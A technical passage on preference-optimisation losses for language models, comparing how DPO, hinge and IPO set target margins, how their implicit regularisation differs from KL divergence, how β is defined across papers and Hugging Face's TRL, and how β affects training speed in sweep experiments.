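For the hinge loss, both terms are linear in Δ between −1/β and 1/β. Their combined slope is −(2p − 1)β, which is negative when p is above 0.5, so the average loss falls until Δ reaches 1/β. Beyond that point only the minority's term remains, and the loss rises with slope (1 − p)β. The minimum is therefore at Δ = 1/β for every p between 0.5 and 1. At p = 1 the minority's term disappears, and any larger margin gives the same loss.

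For IPO, the average loss is a weighted sum of two parabolas with their minima at +1/(2β) and −1/(2β). The best margin is the weighted average of these points, (2p − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1 the results are:

| Agreement p | DPO | Hinge | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 | no limit | 10 or more | 5 |

A margin of 46 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about $10^{20}$. DPO's problem begins well before unanimity, as the jump from 13.9 to 46 shows. At 60% agreement, DPO's best margin is smaller than hinge's, and the two are equal at 73%. At the same β, DPO's best margin is always at least four times IPO's.

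None of the three formulas contains the reference model's odds. Suppose 80% of judges prefer an answer, and the reference model already favours it by 4 to 1. The DPO loss at β = 1 is still minimised at a margin of 1.39, which raises the odds fourfold, to 16 to 1. If the reference model had started at 1 to 1, the same margin would have given odds of 4 to 1, matching the judges.

Hu and colleagues prove this for losses that depend on the two models only through Δ or a similar comparison of probability ratios. If two prompts have the same level of agreement, such a loss pushes the model toward the same change on both. It therefore cannot improve the model on a prompt where the reference is poor without also moving it on one where the reference was already right. IPO and DPO both have this limitation at every β.

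How serious this amplification is depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues want the model's probabilities to match how opinion is divided, so they regard odds of 16 to 1 as damage. A developer who wants the better answer as often as possible would welcome those odds. The amplification comes from the RLHF objective, whose solution multiplies the reference probabilities by a function of reward. Hu and colleagues' alternative, EXPO, drops that objective. One version fits the model's own odds to the labels and adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model.

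Another approach keeps the DPO form but adds a margin that varies between pairs. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives this margin from a constrained version of RLHF. In its practical form, the margin depends on the reference probabilities of the two answers and is largest when both are unlikely. Setting its coefficient to zero gives ordinary DPO.

### A squared penalty on the dataset's answers

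If DPO has no explicit KL term, what restrains it when judges disagree? Tang and colleagues answer this with a Taylor expansion around Δ = 0, where training begins. For a smooth loss f(βΔ),

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\Delta)\big]\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]+\frac{f''(0)\,\beta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the linear term rewards larger margins in favour of the preferred answers. The quadratic term penalises margins of either sign and is zero when the model matches its reference on the dataset's answers. The averages run over the pairs in the dataset.

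For IPO the expansion is exact, since the loss is already quadratic. For DPO, f′(0) = −1/2 and f″(0) = 1/4, so the loss for one pair is approximately

$$\log 2-\frac{\beta\Delta}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}.$$

Near Δ = 0, the DPO loss is approximately a parabola with its minimum at Δ = 2/β. The IPO loss has its minimum at the same Δ when its β is a quarter as large, so near the start of training DPO at β = 0.1 resembles IPO at β = 0.025.

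The parabola approximates the DPO loss well when Δ is small. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, the parabola gives 0.318 and the true loss is 0.313. At Δ = 40, the parabola is back up to 0.693, its value at Δ = 0, while the true loss has fallen to 0.018.

The same comparison explains the table of best margins. The parabola puts the best margin at 2(2p − 1)/β, which at β = 0.1 is 4 for 60% agreement, 12 for 80% and 19.6 for 99%. The exact DPO values are 4.1, 13.9 and 46. DPO therefore limits drift to almost the same degree as IPO with a smaller β when opinion is fairly evenly split, but its best margin is much larger when agreement is high.

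The expansion fails for hinge, whose regularisation comes entirely from the corner at Δ = 1/β. The loss is linear around Δ = 0, so f″(0) = 0 and the quadratic term vanishes. Derivatives at zero don't capture the corner, so the expansion wrongly implies that hinge has no regularisation.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses only the linear part of the hinge loss, because it assumes that training ends before any pair reaches the corner where the loss becomes zero. The slope is constant there, and the number and size of the training steps determine how far the model moves from the reference.

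### Why the dataset penalty is not KL divergence

The KL divergence in RLHF is an average over answers that the current model would write. Tang and colleagues show that its gradient nevertheless has a similar form. If y and y′ are two independent answers from the current model, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \propto\ \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\Delta(y,y')^2\big],$$

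where Δ(y, y′) is the log-ratio margin between them. Both penalties therefore push squared margins towards zero. The dataset penalty does so on a fixed collection of answers, possibly written by other models years earlier, while the KL penalty does so on whatever the model currently tends to write. If training shifts probability to answers outside the dataset, KL divergence registers the change and the dataset penalty may not.

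Two trained models can have the same loss but drift from the reference model by very different amounts. Suppose the reference model gives three answers a probability of one third each, and the dataset compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$. One trained model gives the three answers probabilities of 40%, 26.7% and 33.3%, and another gives them 3%, 2% and 95%. In both, $y_1$ is 1.5 times as likely as $y_2$, so Δ is 0.41 and any loss that depends only on Δ has the same value. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.013 for the first model and 0.87 for the second.

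Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that IPO has infinitely many solutions when the dataset omits an answer that the reference model can give. Their proof of a unique solution requires the dataset's source to cover the same answers as the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects more generally that IPO and DPO keep the ratio of two probabilities near its reference value, but not the probabilities themselves. No choice of β changes this. The original SLiC-HF loss includes a cross-entropy term that acts on the probability of a single answer. *RePO* (2025) describes this term as a substitute for an explicit KL penalty, but the reference-normalised hinge lacks it.

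Reducing one penalty need not reduce the other, even when both are lowest at the reference model. Tang and colleagues construct an example in which the answers are points on a line. The reference distribution is a mixture of three Gaussians, or bell curves, centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The trained distribution is a copy of it shifted by c, and the dataset comes from three narrower Gaussians at randomly chosen positions. Both penalties are zero at c = 0, but the dataset penalty also has low points at values of c far from zero, where gradient descent could get stuck while the KL divergence is still large. They found such a case within five attempts. The example shows that this mismatch is possible, but not how often it occurs in language models, where training begins at the reference model, the equivalent of c = 0.

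Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models of 700 million parameters and recorded the KL divergence and the dataset penalty over 20,000 steps. With the squared loss and a large β, the two rose together. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and its relationship to the KL divergence became erratic. The other losses followed a similar pattern, though the KL divergence swung somewhat more under the logistic loss.

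In the range where KL divergence and the dataset penalty (half the average of Δ²) moved together, KL divergence ran from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. Both span a factor of about 100, with KL divergence about ten times higher throughout, although Tang and colleagues describe its variation as much more drastic. A penalty of 3.2 corresponds to a typical margin of about 2.5, half of IPO's target at β = 0.1. A model that meets its targets at that setting is therefore outside the range where the penalty was a good guide to KL divergence.

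### Does the unanimity argument apply to real training?

Tang and colleagues reply that preferences between real answers are almost never deterministic, and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably when they are not. The table of best margins supports the second claim. But many public datasets have one label per pair, and Hu and colleagues show that DPO's best solution for such data does not depend on the reference model at any β. IPO's solution still depends on it.

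A dataset with one label per pair can still contain disagreement between similar pairs. Suppose it has 100 pairs with nearly identical content, with 80 labelled one way and 20 the other. A model that can't tell these pairs apart must give them all the same margin, and the best such margin under DPO is 13.9 at β = 0.1. If the model can fit every pair separately, the best margin for each is infinite, because each pair has only one label. Infinite optimal margins therefore matter to the extent that the model memorises individual pairs.

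Results in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) suggest that this can happen. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on human choices between Reddit summaries. In the last training batch, the average margin under DPO with β = 0.1 was 73. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that 99.9% of judges would agree, which is hard to believe when an estimated 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. Under squared loss with β = 0.5, the average margin was below 5. The difference in β explains part of the gap, but DPO's margin is extreme even without the comparison.

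Early stopping is the second defence of DPO, and Azar and colleagues themselves mention it. In Kruzhilov's model, DPO effectively stops once its push becomes too small to matter. Agarwal and colleagues note that stopping gradient descent early is equivalent to limiting how far the weights can move from their starting values. This restrains the model, but the limit depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β. Early stopping also weakens the link with RLHF, because the derivation of DPO assumes that only the KL penalty restricts the solution. In practice, DPO-trained models still resemble their reference, more so at larger β, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to such hidden constraints.

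Developers can also smooth the labels, as cDPO does. With an assumed error rate of ε, a unanimous pair behaves like one with an agreement of 1 − ε, so DPO's best margin becomes

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

and β controls it again. At β = 0.1, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this target from 22 to 46. To match IPO's target of 5 at the same β, ε would have to be 0.38, which treats the labels as little better than guesses. Raising β to 0.44 with ε = 0.1 gives the same target. Smoothing thus removes the problem of infinite margins without adopting IPO's squared loss, whose push on outliers has no ceiling. It does require a second setting, and the resulting target is as uniform across pairs as IPO's.

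### Curvature, coverage and misfit

Agarwal and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer squared loss. In their analysis, when a trained model's average loss is slightly above the minimum, its distance from the ideal solution for that loss, measured in KL divergence, depends on the loss's curvature (its second derivative with respect to Δ). A model with nearly the lowest loss must have nearly the right margins if the loss curves sharply, but its margins can be far off if the loss is almost flat.

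IPO's loss has a curvature of 2 at every margin, while DPO's curvature is $\beta^2\sigma(\beta\Delta)\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which falls exponentially as the margin grows. For a pair with 99% agreement and β = 0.1, the margin that minimises DPO's average loss is 46. At a margin of 60, the average loss is less than 0.007 higher, about 1% of the loss at the start of training. The loss therefore only weakly constrains where the model stops between 46 and 60.

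Hinge falls outside this theorem, which requires the best margin to vary with the level of agreement.

The result favours IPO only in how reliably a low loss leads to the loss's own ideal solution. It doesn't show that this solution is the better one. Squared loss corresponds to a model in which the chance of winning rises linearly with the difference in reward, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than Bradley–Terry. Their bound also depends on how well the dataset covers the answers that the ideal model would give. When coverage is poor, a model trained with either loss can have small errors on the dataset but large errors elsewhere.

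DPO may be unable to fit the preferences exactly. Suppose 80% of judges prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. DPO's margin for A over C is the sum of its margins for A over B and B over C, so a model that matches both figures must predict that 94% prefer A to C. If only 80% do, no DPO-trained model can match all three figures, even though the majority preferences give a consistent ranking.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this misfit by adding up the log-odds around every triangle of answers, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. The sum is zero for all triangles exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. They prove that the average squared sum contributes to an upper limit on DPO's unavoidable excess loss and, if the preferences and scores stay within fixed bounds, also sets a lower limit. A larger network can reduce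 other errors but not this one. IPO's margins must also sum to zero around every triangle, so it could not meet all three targets in the bandit experiment. But its original objective uses only average win rates, which exist for any set of preferences, including cyclic ones.

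## What the temperature and margin settings mean in papers and code

A target margin of 10 requires δ = 10 in Zhao and colleagues' hinge loss and γ = 0.1 in Liu and colleagues'. For IPO, the same target requires τ = 0.05 in Azar and colleagues' formula but β = 0.1 in Tang and colleagues'. Libraries such as those of Hugging Face and Cerebras have a single setting, β, for every loss. Two studies can therefore report the same number but train their models towards different margins.

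### From SLiC's margin to β

Zhao and colleagues' δ is a margin, and Liu and colleagues' γ is its reciprocal, 1/δ. Raising δ or lowering γ therefore makes the model move further from where it started. Hugging Face's trainer uses γ under the name β.

The conversion is approximate because SLiC-HF's ranking term leaves out the reference model. A SLiC-HF margin of δ corresponds to a target on Δ of δ minus the preferred answer's lead under the reference model, and that lead differs from pair to pair. Cerebras's loss class can compute the loss with or without the reference model. Its reference-free option treats all answers as equally likely under the reference model, so Δ becomes the preferred answer's lead under the trained model alone. With that option and β = 1, the hinge branch computes SLiC-HF's ranking term with its original margin of 1.

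### Four published forms of IPO

In the conference version of their paper, Azar and colleagues multiply the squared error by the coefficient, which gives τ(Δ − 1/(2τ))². Cerebras's code omits the factor. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) has a third form, (½ − βΔ)². With β as the name of the coefficient throughout, the three are multiples of one another:

$$\Big(\beta\Delta-\frac12\Big)^2=\beta\cdot\Big[\beta\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]=\beta^2\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

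All three forms have their minimum at Δ = 1/(2β), so for a given β the same model minimises them all, but they differ in scale. At β = 0.1, the loss of an untrained pair is 25 in the library form, 2.5 in the conference form and 0.25 in the third, and the initial gradient varies in the same proportion. Adam largely cancels this difference when IPO is the only loss, but not when a developer adds a second one. Hugging Face's trainer, for example, can combine IPO with a cross-entropy term on the preferred answers. With equal weights and β = 0.1, IPO would weigh a hundred times more relative to that term in the library form than in the third.

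In their table of losses, Tang and colleagues give IPO as (βΔ − 1)² and attribute this form to Azar and colleagues. Its minimum is at Δ = 1/β, twice the original's, so it isn't a rescaled version of the original loss. The minimum differs because Azar and colleagues label a win 1 and a loss 0, while the classification view uses +1 and −1. Doubling the distance between the labels doubles the fitted differences between answers.

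With Tang and colleagues' formula for the squared loss, the optimal reward for each answer is twice its win rate plus a constant, although they say it is the win rate plus a constant. In Azar and colleagues' example with two answers and a unanimous preference, the original IPO has its optimum at Δ = 0.5 when β = 1, while Tang and colleagues' version has it at Δ = 1. Reproducing the second result with library code requires halving β.

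The table converts each setting into the β of a library whose IPO loss is (Δ − 1/(2β))². All rows assume log-probabilities summed over the whole answer.

| Source and setting | Loss | Target margin | Library β | Value for a target of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, δ | Plain hinge | δ, without the reference model | 1/δ, reference-free | 10 |
| Liu and colleagues, γ = 1/δ | Normalised hinge | 1/γ | γ | 0.1 |
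| Azar and colleagues, τ | IPO | 1/(2τ) | τ | 0.05 |
| *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, β | IPO | 1/(2β) | β | 0.05 |
| Tang and colleagues, β | Normalised hinge | 1/β | β | 0.1 |
| Tang and colleagues, β | IPO | 1/β | β/2 | 0.1 |
| Libraries, β | Normalised hinge | 1/β | β | 0.1 |
| Libraries, β | IPO | 1/(2β) | β | 0.05 |

DPO's coefficient needs no conversion, because Azar and colleagues' τ, Tang and colleagues' β and the libraries' β are the same coefficient in the logistic loss. It does not set a fixed target.

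### Summing and averaging over tokens

Some code divides an answer's summed log-probability by its number of tokens, |y|, before it computes the loss. The margin then becomes

$$\bar\Delta=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

Suppose both answers have 200 tokens and β = 0.1, so IPO's target is 5. If the code sums log-probabilities over tokens, the pair reaches its target when Δ = 5, which is 0.025 per token. If the change is split equally between the two answers, each token of the preferred answer becomes about 1% more likely on average, and each token of the rejected answer about 1% less likely.

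If the code averages log-probabilities over tokens, the target is 5 per token, or 1,000 for the whole answer. If the preferred answer's tokens start with a typical probability of one half, making them all certain adds only 0.69 per token. The other 4.31 has to come from the rejected answer, whose tokens would each have to become about 74 times less likely.

If both answers have n tokens, $\bar\Delta$ is Δ/n, so averaged IPO has the same optimum as summed IPO with a coefficient of β/n. To get the summed target of 5 on 200-token answers, a developer who averages would need β = 20. If every answer has 200 tokens, averaging at β = 0.1 raises the upper limit on IPO's KL divergence from 1/β = 10 to 2,000, which is too high to have any effect in practice.

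Training usually ends long before the average margin gets near 5. At a summed margin of 50 over 200 tokens, the average is 0.25, and the magnitude of IPO's gradient with respect to that average has fallen only from 10 to 9.5. For a badly misranked pair at −50, it has risen only to 10.5. The loss is almost linear over this range. Averaged IPO at β = 0.1 therefore has no effective target and lacks the squared loss's usual strong reaction to outliers, so it behaves much like a hinge loss whose pairs never reach the margin.

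There is still a good reason to average. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* points out that supervised training normally averages its loss over tokens, so answer length doesn't affect the scale, whereas preference losses use sums that depend on length. A summed target of 5 requires a shift of 0.25 per token from a pair of 20-token answers but only 0.01 from a pair of 500-token answers, while an averaged target requires the same shift per token from both.

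When the two answers differ in length, no choice of β makes summing and averaging the token log-probabilities equivalent, and a pair can count as correctly ranked under one rule but not the other. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of a 400-token preferred answer by 10 and of a 100-token rejected answer by 8. The summed margin is −10 + 8 = −2, so the pair counts as misranked. Per token, the log-probability has fallen by 0.025 for the preferred answer and 0.08 for the rejected one, so the averaged margin is +0.055 and the pair counts as correctly ranked.

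DPO has the same choice. Hugging Face's trainer sums token log-probabilities by default and offers a length-normalised version called "sigmoid_norm". With β = 0.1 and a length-averaged margin of 0.25, the gradient weight in that version is still about 99% of its initial value, so a β that suits ordinary DPO leaves the averaged loss almost linear too.

### Hugging Face's conventions and the IPO correction

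Hugging Face's current manual sets β to 0.1 by default for every loss. It describes β both as the strength of the preference signal and as a control on deviation from the reference model, with higher values allowing less deviation. Both descriptions are correct for DPO, because the initial gradient is proportional to β and the optimal margin is inversely proportional to it. The manual defines β as the reciprocal of the margin for hinge and as Azar and colleagues' τ for IPO.

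The trainer can also add several losses with separate weights, but they share one β. If a developer combined hinge and IPO with equal weights at the default β, then for a pair with Δ between 5 and 10, IPO would lower Δ towards 5 while hinge would raise it towards 10. With summed log-probabilities, their gradients would cancel at Δ = 5.05, so the hinge term would have almost no effect.

Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists configurations meant to reproduce the settings of published papers. The table compares the target margins these configurations produce with those in the papers.

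| Method | β in the configuration | Resulting target | Target in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | None | None |
| SLiC-HF | Not given, so 0.1 | 10 | 1, without the reference model |
| Liu and colleagues' hinge | 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| IPO | Not given, so 0.1 | 5 | Varied with τ |

The SLiC-HF configuration does not reproduce the original loss. The margin is ten times too large and applies to Δ instead of the model's own lead, and the cross-entropy term is missing. Setting β to 1 and adding the trainer's cross-entropy loss would come closer, though the reference model would remain in the ranking term. The IPO configuration has a learning rate of 0.01, which Azar and colleagues used for bandit problems with a few adjustable scores. That rate is 10,000 times the trainer's default of one millionth and would almost certainly ruin a language model.

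Hugging Face added IPO to TRL, the library that contains the trainer, in version 0.7.5 (release notes titled *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*). The developers corrected the loss in version 0.7.11, in early 2024. They wrote in the release notes, *DPO important fixes*, that they had fixed issues with IPO and that newer experiments now gave consistent results. In March of that year, *RLHF and alternatives* (2024), a guide from the data-labelling software company Argilla, told readers who wanted IPO to install TRL's development version "due to a discrepancy".

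Neither text explains the error, but Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from 2024 describes what the corrected code did. IPO averaged the log-probabilities over the answer "as per the paper", while DPO only summed them. So the correction was a switch from summing to averaging, and at an unchanged β it multiplied the target for a pair of 200-token answers by 200.

Citing the paper to justify averaging is hard to reconcile with its conference version. Azar and colleagues define the margin using the probability of a complete answer, and neither their loss nor their algorithm divides by length. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum also uses the undivided margin. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* likewise counts IPO among the losses that depend on length. Averaging may still be the better engineering choice, but it changes the objective, and the published guarantees do not carry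 over at the same β.

The same edition of the manual also described β as the reciprocal of the gap between the two log-ratios. For β = 0.1, that would make the target gap 10, but the formula, 1/(2β), gives 5. The current manual avoids this mistake by referring to τ, but it no longer specifies whether IPO sums or averages, so users have to check the code of their installed version.

### Comparisons that use one β for every loss

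A study that sets β = 0.1 everywhere compares DPO without a target, hinge with a target of 10, and IPO with a target of 5 or 10, or 1,000 if log-probabilities are averaged over 200-token answers. If one loss does better, the experiment can't show whether the reason is the shape of its curve or a target that happened to suit the data. It shows only which loss works best in that particular library at that setting.

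Hinge and summed IPO have the same target margin when IPO's β is half of hinge's. No fixed ratio matches either of them to DPO, because DPO's best margin depends on how much the judges agree. The table shows which β would give hinge and IPO the same best margin as DPO at β = 0.1, using the library forms with summed log-probabilities.

| Agreement | DPO's best margin | Matching β for hinge | Matching β for IPO |
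|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 0.07 | 0.022 |
| 99% | 46 | 0.02 | 0.011 |

A real dataset contains pairs at all these levels, so any single conversion matches the losses on only some pairs. The matching value for IPO is always well below DPO's, which suggests starting a search in that lower range.

Trying several values of β helps only if the range suits each loss. An older edition of Hugging Face's manual recommended values between 0.1 and 0.5 for DPO. Over this range, on pairs with 80% agreement, the best margin falls from 13.9 to 2.8 for DPO, but from 3 to 0.6 for summed IPO. These margins barely overlap, so a search over the same β values would test large movements away from the reference model for DPO but only small ones for IPO. Tang and colleagues likewise argue that the choice of β should depend on the shape of the loss function.

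A fairer design tunes β separately for each loss, over a range wide enough that the best value is not at its edge, or compares models that have moved equally far from the reference model. Published results should also state the exact formula, how answer length is handled and the library version. In IPO results from TRL around the start of 2024, β = 0.1 could mean a target of 5 for the whole answer or 5 for every token, depending on the version.

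## Why changing β also changes the speed of training

A small β raises DPO's optimal margins but also reduces the gradient weight, β·σ(−βΔ). A model trained with a tiny β may therefore stay close to its reference only because its updates were too small to move it far. Kruzhilov separates the two effects and measures them on language models.

Take one pair and plain gradient descent with a learning rate η. A step moves the weights along ∇Δ by η times the push, so to first order it raises the margin by

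$$\eta\,g^2\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),\qquad g=\|\nabla_\theta\Delta\|.$$

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first step ten times smaller, as a tenfold cut in the learning rate would. In Kruzhilov's runs, the average size of the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% while β varied by a factor of 20.

### The margin at which training stalls

Kruzhilov assumes that a pair effectively stops moving once its push falls below a small value ε. (This ε is unrelated to the label error rate in the earlier formulas.) It lumps together the noise of small batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting the push equal to ε gives the stopping margin:

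$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}=\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta_{\text{stop}}=\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon}-1\Big).$$

DPO's push on a new pair is β/2. If β is 2ε or less, the push starts at or below the threshold ε, and the model should stay where it is. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, a larger β gives a stronger initial push, which carries the pair further before it stalls, but also makes the push fade at a smaller margin.

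Setting the derivative of the stopping margin with respect to β to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, where v = β/ε − 1. The only solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the stopping margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6ε, where it equals about 0.28/ε. For larger β, it falls roughly as log(β/ε)/β.

With ε = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the margin peaks at β = 0.0028. The common setting of β = 0.1 is far above the peak, in the range where raising β reduces the margin.

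### A sweep of β on HelpSteer3

Kruzhilov tested the formula by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 36,299 human preference pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset. Training updated only LoRA adapters, a small set of weights added to the model. It used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0002, batches of 24 pairs and six passes over the data. The table compares the formula's values at ε = 0.0006 with the averages measured on held-out data.

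| β | Stopping margin, formula | Mean margin, measured | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The models at the two ends of the table both stayed near the reference. At β = 0.0005 the updates were too weak to carry the model far, while at β = 0.3 they were strong at first but faded when the margin was still small. The models in the middle moved very far from the reference. A divergence of 0.83 per token amounts to 83 for an answer of 100 tokens.

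The rise and fall are clear in the data, and most settings had two to five random seeds. The evidence for the formula is weaker. Kruzhilov estimated ε from the position of the peak (0.00060) and from the shape of the whole curve (0.00064), but both estimates come from the same sweep, so their agreement isn't an independent test. The formula also overstates the margins, partly because it describes a single pair, while real margins vary widely. At β = 0.0025, the median margin was 87 and the 95th percentile was 708. The fitted curve multiplies the formula by 0.35.

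Training still had an effect in the dead zone, where the two models reached mean margins of 16 and 28. A rough calculation from the paper's own measurements accounts for both numbers without assuming a threshold. While βΔ is small, the push stays near β/2, so the total rise in Δ is about (β/2)g²H, where g is the size of the gradient of Δ averaged over a batch and H is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Kruzhilov puts g at about 250 and H at 0.908, which gives margins of 14 and 28. The two models seem to have moved about as far as their small steps could take them, and more steps would have taken them further. A fixed g doesn't fit the whole curve, though. It would put the peak near β = 0.012, about four times too high, and g grew during training.

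In either account, the position of the peak depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so neither 0.0025 nor 0.003 should be taken as a recommended β or as the point below which DPO generally fails.

### Why loss values cannot be compared across β

The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first model has shifted the log-odds between the two answers twice as much.

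Kruzhilov shows how much this can hide by comparing two sets of runs on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. One set used twice the β and half the learning rate of the other, so the product of the two was the same. The table gives averages over four seeds after six passes over the data. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model, here Qwen2.5-14B, prefers the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions.

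| | β = 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | β = 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 41.5% | 61.4% |
| IFEval, strict, by prompt | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The two models had about the same loss, but the one that drifted three times as far scored 14 points lower on AlpacaEval. This gap is much larger than the variation between seeds, which was about one to two points.

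The losses converge because the product ηβ is the same in both sets. At first every push is close to β/2, so Δ rises at the same speed in both. The runs with β = 0.02 therefore have twice the βΔ and a lower loss early on (0.566 against 0.573 after half a pass), but their push also shrinks sooner. In the runs with β = 0.01, Δ keeps rising until βΔ reaches a similar value, and by then Δ is about twice as large as in the other set.

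Doubling the margin should roughly quadruple the KL divergence if the divergence grows with the square of the margin, as it does for small movements. The measured ratio stayed between 2.9 and 4.1 after the first pass. Three other comparisons fit less neatly:

- On Ministral-3B with a threefold difference in β, where the square rule predicts a ratio of 9, the ratio was between 6.2 and 8.
- On HelpSteer3, with β at 0.05 and 0.1, it was about 10 instead of 4. The model with β = 0.1 had moved so little that sampling error makes this ratio unreliable, and one early estimate of its divergence was even negative.
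- On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 and came together only at the end, while the ratio of divergences stayed between 1.8 and 3.1.

Matching ηβ thus often produces matching loss curves, but it doesn't guarantee them.

The problem is worst when a developer picks β by the lowest validation loss. Suppose every pair ends at a margin of 10 for every β. The loss is then 0.688 at β = 0.001, 0.644 at 0.01 and 0.313 at 0.1, so the largest β gives the lowest loss even though the models are no different. A very small β also makes the loss curve almost flat, even when the model is changing quickly.

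Runs with different values of β can be compared using a metric that doesn't contain β. Kruzhilov uses the KL divergence and a logistic loss on held-out pairs with the coefficient fixed at 1. The average of Δ would also work. Hugging Face's trainer logs the average of βΔ as its reward margin, so users have to divide it by β before comparing runs.

Hinge has the same defect because it also depends only on βΔ. The usual implementation of IPO has a different defect. Its loss on an untrained pair is 1/(4β²), which is 1 at β = 0.5, 25 at 0.1 and 2,500 at 0.01. The square root of the loss is easier to interpret because it gives the typical distance from the target in units of Δ.

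### A rescaled DPO loss

Dividing the DPO loss by β removes β from the front of the gradient. Kruzhilov also subtracts a constant, so that the loss is zero at the start of training:

$$L=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2},\qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta}=-\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

With the rescaled loss, the gradient on a new pair has size one half at every β. Under the same halting rule, training stops at a margin of (1/β)log((1 − ε)/ε). This margin always falls as β rises, and no value of β is too small for training to start. The best model is unchanged, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant and adding a constant doesn't change which model minimises it.

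The loss now has a sensible limit at both extremes of β. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes −Δ/2, which keeps falling as Δ grows. Kruzhilov trained with this limit and found it less stable than any positive β. As β grows, the loss approaches max(0, −Δ), which is, up to a constant factor, the hinge without a margin that Cho examined.

Under plain gradient descent, the rescaled loss is the same as ordinary DPO with the learning rate divided by β, so it shouldn't produce better models than a well-tuned DPO run. In experiments with matched learning rates, the rescaled versions of the two UltraFeedback settings scored 49.4% and 63.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, within about a point of the originals. On HelpSteer3, the rescaled loss scored 55.5% over eight seeds and the standard loss scored 54.7%, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

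Rescaling the loss makes differences between runs with different β visible. In a single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the standard training losses for β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 coincided, while the rescaled losses ended at −17.5 and −9.0, respectively, which differ by a factor of almost two.

Adjusting the learning rate does not remove β's influence on how much each pair counts relative to the others. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives this influence separately from the change in gradient size, for a related loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no reference model. A larger β reduces the weight on pairs with a positive margin and increases it on pairs with a negative one. In DPO, a pair at Δ = −10 gets e^(10β) times the weight of a pair at Δ = +10. That ratio is 1.1 at β = 0.01, 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.5. Lowering β therefore moves training towards weighting all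 pairs equally.

### The same calculation for hinge and IPO

Kruzhilov notes that IPO reverses the relationship between β and the size of the gradient, but ran no experiments with IPO or hinge. The numbers below are derived from the formulas. The first table gives the push on a new pair for DPO, hinge and the four published forms of IPO. Cerebras's code uses the library form.

| Loss | Initial push | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
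|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β/2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Hinge | β | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| IPO, library: (Δ − 1/(2β))² | 1/β | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| IPO, conference: β(Δ − 1/(2β))² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IPO, third form: (½ − βΔ)² | β | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Squared loss of Tang and colleagues: (βΔ − 1)² | 2β | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

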